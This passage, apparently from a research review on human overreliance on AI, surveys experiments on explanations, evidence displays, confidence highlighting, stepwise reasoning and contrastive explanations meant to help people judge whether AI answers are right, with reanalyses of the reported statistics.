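The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits but also seeing the AI's route. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed after each choice to find the amount at which the person had no preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. But highlighting had not clearly reduced overreliance in medium mazes, so people may have given up credits more to save effort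 than to avoid mistakes.

Mazes suit the account unusually well. The team had earlier started two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. They stopped both early because they saw no large effect. They later concluded that even the harder version, with five paragraphs, was too easy because people could skim for the relevant words. Their conclusion is plausible, but it makes the account hard to refute, since whenever an explanation fails to help, someone can say that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. A better test would be to first measure the effort that the task and the explanation require, perhaps with the credit method, and then predict which explanations will work.

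### What an explanation has to show

An explanation can be easy to read and still give no indication of whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this is why explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Their argument has four steps:

1. To outperform both, the person must accept the AI's answer when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Someone who always accepts does only as well as the AI, and someone who never accepts does only as well as they would alone.
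2. To make that choice case by case, the person needs a way to verify whether a particular answer is right.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer. Since an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons or right for bad ones, this usually doesn't settle whether the answer is right.
4. An explanation therefore leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer.

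A highlighted maze route meets this standard. If the route never crosses a wall, the user knows the exit is right without having to search the maze. But a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the exit is wrong, because there may be another way to reach it. A route to one exit is also little help if the task is to find the nearest of three. Fok and Weld expect that users would then need to see the shortest routes to all three.

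A quoted passage can also settle a question. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in an encyclopedia, the user only has to read that sentence. This works only if the source is genuine and reliable. The highlighting also saves little effort if the user could easily have found the sentence without it, as the abandoned Wikipedia studies suggest.

A feature-importance chart, which shows how much each input influenced a prediction, usually doesn't help users check whether the prediction is right. For a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, the chart might show that age and previous arrests counted most. Even if it describes the AI's reasoning perfectly, it can't show whether this person will reoffend, which nobody yet knows. Charts and highlights sometimes expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung.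 But the diagnosis might still be right, so the doctor has to examine the scan from scratch.

Fok and Weld think an explanation can help without fully proving an answer, since even highlighting 90% of a maze route could make the answer easy enough to check. They limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that explanations can also help find faults in a model, as LIME's explanations did with the newsgroup classifier.

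Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, human-AI teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, the teams did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published.

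An explanation might also help without verifying anything, by drawing attention to useful details of the case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value explanations by how much they improve decisions, through verification or otherwise. They prove that an explanation computed only from the AI's inputs and prediction adds no information for a perfectly rational person who already has both. If such an explanation helps real people, they must not have been making full use of the information they had. The proof doesn't apply to an explanation that quotes a source the user hasn't seen, because the quote adds information.

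This objection implies that verification isn't the only route to better decisions, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary explanations are more effective. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. It found that explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Explanations helped most with the hardest mazes, but Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found nearly the opposite. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide which of five professions the subject of each one had. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half of the participants, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the suggestion. They measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help.

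Highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong answers for easy biographies. This benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and for the hardest ones, people accepted slightly more wrong answers with highlighting. The interaction between highlighting and difficulty was statistically significant for accepting wrong answers (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118).

The two experiments made tasks harder in different ways. A larger maze takes more work, but it has a clear solution and anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall, so in the inequality it mainly raises the effort of doing without the explanation. An ambiguous biography takes no more work to read than a clear one, but the reader has no firm opinion to judge the AI's answer against, which lowers the chance that checking catches an error. The benefit for easy biographies is harder to explain by effort, since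 people could classify those themselves, and Zhang's team had expected no effect there.

Overreliance can also appear to rise with difficulty because the AI makes more mistakes on harder tasks. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people exploring data used more AI suggestions on a harder task, and 2.97% of the suggestions they accepted were irrelevant, versus 1.45% on an easier one. But the AI was also less accurate on the harder task, so people would probably have accepted more irrelevant suggestions even if they had been just as careful.

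### Logic questions and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Ruth Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on a verbal and a visual task. For the verbal task, 80 university students each answered ten LSAT questions with suggestions from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was wrong on four of the ten. They defined recovery as choosing the right answer when the AI was wrong, a stricter standard than rejecting the AI's answer.

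| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with correct answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with any other kind of support, and more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal's team, which had found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions.

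Each condition had only 20 people, who saw four wrong answers each. If we treat their 80 judgments as independent, the 20-point rise in recovery has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 points. The paper also prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error. Someone can reject the AI's answer and choose another wrong one, so we can't tell from the recovery rate how often people accepted wrong answers, and we can't calculate d′. Still, a lower threshold for accepting answers would not by itself raise both agreement and recovery.

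These explanations may not have been one-sided, because the researchers' prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each answer choice. If participants saw comments on the alternatives, these may have helped them find the right answer.

Explanations did not help significantly in the visual puzzle experiment described earlier, where recovery was 16.2% with written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In another experiment with these puzzles, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they saw the explanation or heatmap. Their confidence rose at this last step from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

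The effort of checking might explain the difference. Readers can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but they have to translate a sentence about shapes into positions in a picture. This is similar to how people had to trace written directions through a maze. Cohen's team suggest a similar reason but note that the AI model and the quality of the explanations may also have mattered, since both changed along with the task. They also selected the visual puzzles separately for each condition, so some groups may have had harder ones.

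### Misjudging the chance of an error

Whether people check an answer depends on how likely they think it is to be wrong, and they may be badly mistaken about that. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what an LLM told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." This approach misses wrong answers that seem plausible.

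Suppose a user thinks plausible answers are wrong 2% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. In the earlier example, the easy explanation would save them 4.8 minutes on average, but they would expect it to save only about 29 seconds. They would skip the three-minute check even though it was worthwhile. A shorter check would change their mind only if it took less than about 29 seconds.

An explanation can make an error seem less likely. A participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) didn't verify an answer because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), LLM explanations made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people accepted more answers and missed errors as a result.

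Dual-process theory suggests that people may also accept answers on quick intuition, without weighing whether checking is worth the effort. The maze studies offer mixed evidence on whether people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, behave differently. This trait did not clearly change the effect of highlighting in hard mazes, but it did in an unplanned analysis of medium ones.

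Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to minimize the role of trust in their experiments. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", didn't disclose its accuracy and gave no feedback during the main test. This helped them isolate the effects of effort and reward, but their results provide little evidence about how much a chatbot's confident explanation would discourage people from checking.

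## Interfaces that make checking cheaper

In the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking took little effort. For written answers, designers have mainly tried to reduce that effort by putting the evidence beside the answer, so users don't have to look for it, and by breaking the reasoning into steps that users can check one at a time.

### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Greta Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to judge eight claims from fact-checking websites with an AI's help. The AI, a small open model called Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, predicted whether each claim was true and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its predictions were wrong. The screen also had two closed boxes containing the documents behind the prediction, which participants could click to open. They had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and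 doing more research.

One of the claims was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy it took to build. The AI predicted this was false. A third of the participants saw only the prediction and the certainty score. Another third also saw a one-sided explanation, which cited a document saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. The rest saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and showed whether each made the AI more or less certain.

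The researchers didn't report d′ or c, but both follow from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the prediction | Acceptance rate for correct answers | Acceptance rate for wrong answers | d′ | c | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 | 83% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 | 57% |
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 | 55% |

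The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's predictions, right or wrong. The largest difference in d′ was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.16 if we treat every judgment as independent. The experiment could therefore have missed a change of up to about 0.3 in either direction. People with the one-sided explanation accepted slightly more answers, both correct and wrong, than people with no explanation, as in Kim's experiment, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

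A d′ of about 1 means people distinguished right predictions from wrong ones fairly well. The certainty scores couldn't have helped them do this, because the researchers balanced the claims so that high certainty was equally common for right and wrong predictions. The scores still influenced people, who used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

Warren's team credit the evidence, which is plausible, but the design can't isolate its effect because every group had access to the same documents. We don't know how well people would have done without them, relying on what they already knew or on how plausible each claim sounded. Comparing people who opened the documents with people who didn't wouldn't settle this, because people who choose to read may be more careful in other ways.

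We also cannot compare the results directly with Kim's, because Kim's team chose questions that most people get wrong. Warren's participants could choose "do more research" simply because they were in doubt, without having noticed a mistake. In early trials, the researchers asked whether each claim was true or false, but people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the AI's predictions.

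The experiment shows that people will read evidence when it is close at hand. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim's experiment, people opened far fewer of the links. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped, but the fact-checking task may also have prompted people to look at evidence.

Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. Since d′ hardly changed, the explanations may have summarised the documents well enough to replace some of the reading. However, the researchers had checked and lightly edited these explanations, which doesn't happen when a chatbot summarises its own sources.

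### Evidence without the AI's verdict

If one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, a designer could show what the AI found but not what it concluded. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They had paid raters judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot, Gemini, in late 2023 and early 2024 were accurate.

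The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Because it produced these parts separately, the researchers could show raters some of them and hide others. They ran ten versions of the experiment, each with a different group of about 72 raters on average. Raters in every version could also search the web themselves.

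The main results concern 280 difficult sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. The table shows how often raters reached the same verdict as the assistant, including raters who never saw its verdict.

| Help for the rater | Same verdict when the AI was right | Same verdict when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
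| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 36.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 55% figure is calculated from the raters' overall accuracy of 69.8% and their accuracy when the assistant was right. Seeing the reasoning and verdicts made raters agree with the assistant much more often but raised d′ only slightly. Seeing only the search results and quotes raised d′ by about a third of a point. It also significantly improved raters' accuracy when the assistant was right, with no sign of reducing it when the assistant was wrong.

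Jain and colleagues suggest that one reason the quotes did no harm is that an AI that reaches the wrong conclusion may still have found the right documents. This would also explain why hiding the conclusion helps. Search results without selected quotes gave no measurable benefit, perhaps because raters still had to find the relevant passages. But the difference between showing the quotes and only the search results was not significant.

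The team also tried a bonus equal to an hour's pay for raters who got at least 80% right. Unlike the higher pay in the maze experiment, it didn't reduce overreliance on the assistant's reasoning and verdicts.

The benefit of showing quotes didn't last. In a later test with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotes no longer made a significant difference, and full assistance, which included verdicts and confidence scores, made raters less accurate than they were without help.

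The study's assistant alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. Using its answers where it was confident and a majority vote of raters with quotes for the rest raised accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. But those unaided raters came from the first round, while the raters with quotes included people who had practised since then. In the later round, the combination with unaided raters reached 90.3%, so the quotes may have added only about one point. The raters with quotes completed 14.8 ratings an hour, or about four minutes a sentence. A company might pay raters to spend that long, but few chatbot users would.

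### Linking each claim to its source

When a citation comes at the end of a paragraph, readers can't tell which of the paragraph's claims the source supports. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits both the AI's answer and its source papers into individual claims and matches them. Readers can see which claims in the answer are supported, which are not, and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out. Omissions are otherwise hard to notice, because readers can't tell from an accurate sentence what is missing.

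The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited two Gemini-written drafts about missions to Mars. One draft compared four papers and the other defended one of them against criticism. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler interface that let them click on a sentence in an answer to see the source text. The experiment therefore tested the value of more detailed evidence.

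| | Source text only | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of final text to the AI's draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered trust and usability ratings, but people edited the drafts about as much as before. The 20-minute guideline for each draft was part of the problem. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one participant wrote. Others complained about slow responses and a cluttered screen. A display that shows many more claims can make each one easier to check but still increase the total work.

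The similarity score counts changed words but doesn't measure whether the changes corrected mistakes. Someone who fixed the only false number in a draft would appear to rely on the AI almost completely. The study therefore doesn't show whether people caught more errors with PaperTrail, but its results are a reason not to infer better checking from lower trust.

PaperTrail's analysis also makes mistakes. Its method for extracting claims recovered 62% of the reference claims in one test and 88% in another. A model wrote the reference claims for the first test, so some may have been poor. An "unsupported" label can therefore mean either that the answer is wrong or that the software missed the evidence, and the reader has to find out which.

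### Highlighting uncertain passages

Interfaces can also save users effort by marking which parts of an answer to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare cars with an LLM-based search tool. In the hardest task, the tool listed a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it reported the space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 26% of participants got the task right without highlighting, compared with 53% when colour marked low-confidence information and 58% when colours marked both high- and low-confidence information.

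This is a large improvement for a small change to the screen, and readers can see a coloured number without opening anything. But the result comes from a task in which the highlighting flagged the tool's mistake. To know whether highlighting helps people tell correct information from incorrect information, we would also need to measure how often they reject correct information because of its colour. People rated the search experience slightly lower with highlighting, at 3.9 when it marked only low confidence and 3.7 when it used both colours, than without it, at 4.2.

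How much highlighting can help depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* on tasks such as fact-checking and spotting unsafe actions by AI systems. Claude Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure was 68% for Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing.

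Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 73% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.87. At that d′, a system that flagged 70% of wrong answers would also flag about 37% of correct ones. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the system would flag 35 of the 50 wrong answers in every thousand and about 350 of the correct ones, so only about one flag in eleven would mark an error. Users who found this out might reasonably stop looking at the flags. Highlighting individual facts may work better than scoring whole answers, but it has the same problem whenever the model is confident and wrong.

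### Reasoning in steps

Sometimes an answer is hard to check because its reasoning is hard to follow. For example, a bathroom floor might be ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. To find its area in square feet, a solution converts 60 inches to 5 feet and 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies to get 50. If it wrongly converts 60 inches to 6 feet, the answer will be wrong even if the rest of the arithmetic is correct. A reader is more likely to notice the mistake if the interface shows the conversion separately instead of within a paragraph.

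*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting solutions to school maths problems. The first was ordinary text. The second showed one step at a time, the third wrote each step as a line of simple program code, and the fourth was a graph that drew quantities as boxes connected by the operations between them. The last three also summarised the problem, showed each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

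The researchers randomly assigned each student to one format and analysed results from 125 students. Each student judged ten solutions and, if they thought one was wrong, had to say which step contained the error.

| Format | Correct judgments | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepwise | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
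| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers made significantly more correct judgments with each of the three interactive formats than with text, and the interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. No two formats differed significantly in the time readers took. The results therefore suggest that interactive formats improve checking without taking readers longer, which would be rare among the designs researchers have tested.

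However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. An interface could therefore raise scores just by making students more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say they wanted to include nine types of error without tiring the students.

From the published averages, we can still work out what share of the wrong solutions students accepted, within a range that holds however they judged the one correct solution. Students using text accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions, and those using the graph accepted between 5% and 16%. These ranges don't overlap, so graph users in the study accepted fewer wrong solutions. We can't tell whether they also accepted the correct one less often.

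If students accepted 90% of correct solutions in both formats, d′ would be 1.85 for text and 2.32 for the graph, a clear improvement. But if the graph made students so suspicious that they accepted only 60% of correct solutions, its d′ would be 1.45, lower than for text. Students made only about 31 judgments of correct solutions in each format, too few to rule out a sizeable change in the acceptance rate.

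The results for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because suspicion alone doesn't help someone locate an error. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who guessed would have found the wrong step at most a quarter of the time. Graph users found it 85.2% of the time and text users 66.1%. The interactive formats therefore probably helped students find real mistakes, though the experiment provides little evidence about how often students saw mistakes where there were none.

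False alarms would matter much more with an accurate AI. If an AI got 950 of 1,000 solutions right and students accepted correct solutions equally often in both formats, the graph would help them catch about seven more of the 50 wrong ones. But if the graph also made them reject just 0.7 percentage points more of the correct ones, it would cause as many mistakes as it prevented.

The statistics also appear to contain a printing error. The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for correct judgments, for finding the wrong step and for time. H compares the rankings of the four groups on one outcome, and three such different outcomes would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of the results are probably copies. The time result looks especially doubtful because the group averages differ by at most seven seconds, while times within each group varied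 by about 40 seconds around the average. The comparisons between pairs of formats have distinct values, so the better evidence for the interactive formats doesn't depend on H.

The participants were university students checking maths for children, and they could have solved most of these problems themselves. They also knew their task was to look for errors. Readers who trust an answer may never press the button for the next step.

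### When the AI fills in the steps

A person can also check steps too quickly. Shi and colleagues tested a system in which Gemini split each task into smaller questions, filled in high-confidence answers, and left the other questions to a human rater. Gemini then combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review. The study had 416 raters, and the researchers combined three raters' judgments on each item.

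Raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with the smaller questions. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points when Gemini's own answer to an item was right, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when it was wrong. This loss matters most if the raters are there to catch the AI's mistakes. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, for example, their accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%.

On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own. Gemini also had no web search, so raters had few new facts to check those answers against. The researchers caution that comparing these groups doesn't prove that the help caused the differences. Still, the pattern suggests that dividing a task into steps does little to improve oversight if each step comes with a plausible answer and no independent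 way to check it.

### Watching a program run

Users can check a program by running it, which they can't do with most written arguments. Live programming makes this easier by showing the values of variables beside the code and updating them as the code changes. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi and colleagues compared how programmers with and without this display judged whether code suggested by an AI was right.

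In one task, three programmers without the display accepted code that was mostly but not fully correct. They hadn't looked at enough of what the program did when it ran, and one hadn't run it at all. One suggestion in this task was labeled in its opening comment as breaking ties alphabetically, but the code didn't do this. The comment worked like a one-sided explanation because it described what the code should have done. In another task, three programmers without the display couldn't tell in time whether the suggestions were right.

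Nobody with the display made either mistake, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.206 for each task). An exact test gives that p-value when three of nine people in one group make a mistake and none of eight in the other do, so the experiment was too small to settle the question.

Seeing the output may not be enough for users to catch errors. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) studied 20 people who could write SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Half wrote their own queries, and half asked questions in plain English, which a tool using GPT-4o turned into SQL that they could read and edit. The tool's users spent 31% less time per query but got only 46% of the queries right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

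Most of the wrong queries ran without an error message and returned a believable table, so the results gave no warning. A programmer who knows that a list should start with "apple" can spot a wrong value immediately, but someone who asks a database for last year's sales usually doesn't know the total in advance.

Other tools try to make the query itself easier to check. Ipeirotis and Zheng review an experiment by Ning and colleagues, who gave people a step-by-step view, a graph or a dialogue to help them find and repair errors in AI-written SQL. None significantly improved accuracy or speed over editing the SQL directly, although people liked the step-by-step explanations. Ning's team thought this was mainly because their study used errors from better models, which were harder than the errors in earlier studies. They also noted that the tools did little to help people confirm that their repairs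 were right.

A later tool, SQLucid, links each part of the user's question to the matching part of the query, explains it in words and lets the user edit it. In a test with 30 people, its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools. This doesn't contradict Ning's result, because the experiment compared SQLucid with other checking tools, not with editing the SQL directly. The SQLucid result suggests that steps help more when users can see which part of their request each step should carry out.

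### Errors that remain hard to see

Evidence on the screen can reassure people when it shouldn't. Warren's team removed source names so that familiar ones wouldn't sway anyone. Participants complained about this and looked for other clues, and some treated documents containing statistics as more credible. But statistics are easy to quote out of context, and a model can invent them. The risk of false reassurance is greater with ordinary chatbots, whose links many people never open.

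A reader who opens the source may find that the quote is genuine but doesn't support the claim. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the assistant could only use quotes that appeared word for word in its search results, which ruled out invented ones. The researchers still warned raters that a quote might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Software can check that a quote appears in the source, but someone still has to judge whether it is true and answers the question.

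In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a chatbot's answer can go wrong. The chatbot may misstate the evidence it retrieved, it may have retrieved the wrong evidence, or the database it searched may be wrong or incomplete. In their example, someone asks why spinach is good for gout. An early version of their system recognised gout but not spinach, so it never looked spinach up. The user could learn this only by noticing that spinach was missing from a table.

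Their finished interface shows the evidence before the answer and lets users correct the search and run it again. Six people with experience in food science tried it, and some traced problems in an answer back to the evidence or the search. But they could recognise gaps in the database only from their own knowledge, because nothing on the screen showed that a fact was missing. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many more errors the interface helps people catch.

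Showing the reasoning in steps has a similar limitation. The claim about gorilla hair would fit the graph format: humans have about 1,500 hairs per square inch, gorillas have about 3,500, and 3,500 is more than twice 1,500. The logic and arithmetic are correct, but the figure for gorillas is false. Someone checking only the logic could reasonably accept the answer. To catch the mistake, they would need a reliable source for the gorilla figure.

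The displayed steps may also not be the ones that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that any explanation carries this risk. A user who finds a bad step may therefore reject a correct answer. For a sum, they can correct the step and recalculate, but for a medical or legal question they still have to check whether the conclusion is true.

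## Explaining why this answer and not another

Most of the explanations described so far give reasons for the AI's answer without comparing it with a particular alternative. But someone who asks why the AI answered P often expected a different answer, Q, and wants to know why it answered P rather than Q. A contrastive explanation answers that question. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the "fact" and Q the "foil."

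In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates. The table uses this question, with simplified wording, to show how a contrastive explanation differs from other kinds of help.

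| Kind of help | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | Pilates suits Natalie's fitness level, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. |
| Contrastive explanation | Resistance training builds more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, which Natalie also wants. |
| Two-sided explanation | For pilates: it improves flexibility. Against pilates: it builds muscle slowly. |
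| Counterfactual explanation | If Natalie wanted only to build muscle, the AI would suggest resistance training. |
| Options with evidence | Arguments for and against pilates, resistance training and swimming, with no recommendation. |

The contrastive explanation leaves out anything the two exercises have in common, so its content depends on the foil. If the user had expected boxing, the main reason for choosing pilates might be that boxing is too strenuous for Natalie. The explanation may include an advantage of the foil, but it still supports the AI's answer. A two-sided explanation also gives reasons to reject the answer and doesn't need a particular alternative.

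A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have produced a different answer. It can expose a bad basis for a recommendation, such as when changing only Natalie's name would change the recommended exercise. But a sensible counterfactual doesn't show that the answer is right, because an AI with wrong information about pilates could still adjust its recommendation sensibly if Natalie's goals changed.

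When there are only two possible answers, these categories overlap, because an argument against "yes" is an argument for "no". Some papers also use the terms differently; for instance, Si and colleagues (2024) call two-sided explanations "contrastive".

### Choosing the foil

Software that produces contrastive explanations often uses the model's second choice as the foil, which is easy to find but may not be the answer the user was considering. The system could instead ask for the user's answer first. This gives it the right foil but adds a step, and people tend to dislike getting AI advice after they have made a decision. In fields with established guidelines, the foil could be the standard recommendation.

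Buçinca and colleagues tried to predict the user's answer without asking. Their system worked in four steps:

1. It scored each exercise on how well it matched the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The researchers learned how much weight to give each feature from an exercise scientist's choices. The highest-scoring exercise was the fact.
2. It scored the exercises again with weights learned from 100 choices by 20 people without this expertise. The highest-scoring exercise other than the fact was the foil.
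3. It compared the fact and the foil on each feature, using the expert's weights.
4. GPT-4 turned the differences into a short explanation.

The third step uses this formula for each feature:

difference = expert's weight × (match for the fact − match for the foil)

A positive difference favours the AI's suggestion, and a negative one favours the foil. The explanation omits features with a difference of zero. For Natalie, flexibility favoured pilates and muscle building favoured resistance training.

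In a test on simulated characters, the predicted foil matched the model's second choice about 63% of the time. The prediction was fairly rough, since the model of human choices correctly picked which of two exercises a person would prefer only 69% of the time. People also disagreed a lot about the best exercise for some characters, so a model of each user might do better.

### Better skills, but no fewer errors accepted

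The experiment compared this design with four others, using results from 628 people. Each person worked alone to choose exercises for five characters, then chose for 14 more in their assigned condition, then worked alone again for another five. They chose from seven exercises and were right about 30% of the time when working alone. The AI was right for 10 of the 14 characters.

One group never had AI, and another saw one-sided explanations. Two groups saw contrastive explanations, with either the predicted foil or a random one, labeled on screen as the choice many people would make. The last group answered first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's suggestion was better than their own answer. If they had already chosen the AI's suggestion, they saw a one-sided explanation.

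| Condition | Acceptance rate for wrong answers | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 54% | 41% |
| Contrastive, user's own answer as foil | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen explanations with a predicted foil scored eight percentage points higher on the final five questions than those who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). That is less than half a question per person, and the test came immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the gain would last. People also seemed to learn more from a predicted foil than from a random one, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

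The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the groups with AI. This could have made those groups look better.

Improving someone's skill is different from helping them catch a wrong AI answer. A person who has learned more about exercise might be better at spotting bad suggestions in future, but the final questions didn't test this because they included no AI suggestions. While the AI was present, people accepted 58% of its wrong suggestions whether they saw a one-sided explanation or one with a predicted foil. Their overall accuracy was also similar, at 58% with the one-sided explanation and 56% with the predicted foil.

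We can roughly estimate d′, a measure of how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help found the right exercise about 14% of the time on average. If that rate was the same in both groups, people accepted about 76% of correct suggestions with one-sided explanations and 73% with a predicted foil. Those figures give a d′ of about 0.5 and 0.4 respectively, so there is no sign that the contrast helped.

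The design of the experiment may explain this. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and the foil was their next most likely wrong choice. Someone who compared the two carefully could only conclude that one wrong answer was better than the other. Because the wrong suggestions were so tempting, some people would probably also have chosen them without the AI.

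We therefore can't tell from the experiment what happens when the foil is right. In practice, this will happen whenever the AI is wrong and the system correctly predicts that the user would have been right. Seeing the right answer might help the user, but the explanation would give reasons against it. One reason for concern is that people in the group that answered first accepted 59% of wrong suggestions, even though earlier research had found that answering first reduces overreliance. Buçinca's team suspect that the explanations were more persuasive because they were direct criticisms of the person's own choice.

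When people rejected the AI's suggestion, they were also more likely to choose the foil if the explanation had mentioned it. They chose a random foil about as often as a predicted one, so a foil can act as a second recommendation even when nothing supports it.

The contrastive design did not seem to take more effort, since the groups gave similar ratings of how mentally demanding the task was. People who saw the contrast before answering felt freer to make their own choice than people who saw one-sided explanations or had their own answers criticised.

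### A second model that disagrees

A contrastive explanation mentions an alternative answer without making the case for it. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) used a second model to provide a dissenting explanation, which supports a different prediction for the same case. Unlike in a debate, the two models don't respond to each other.

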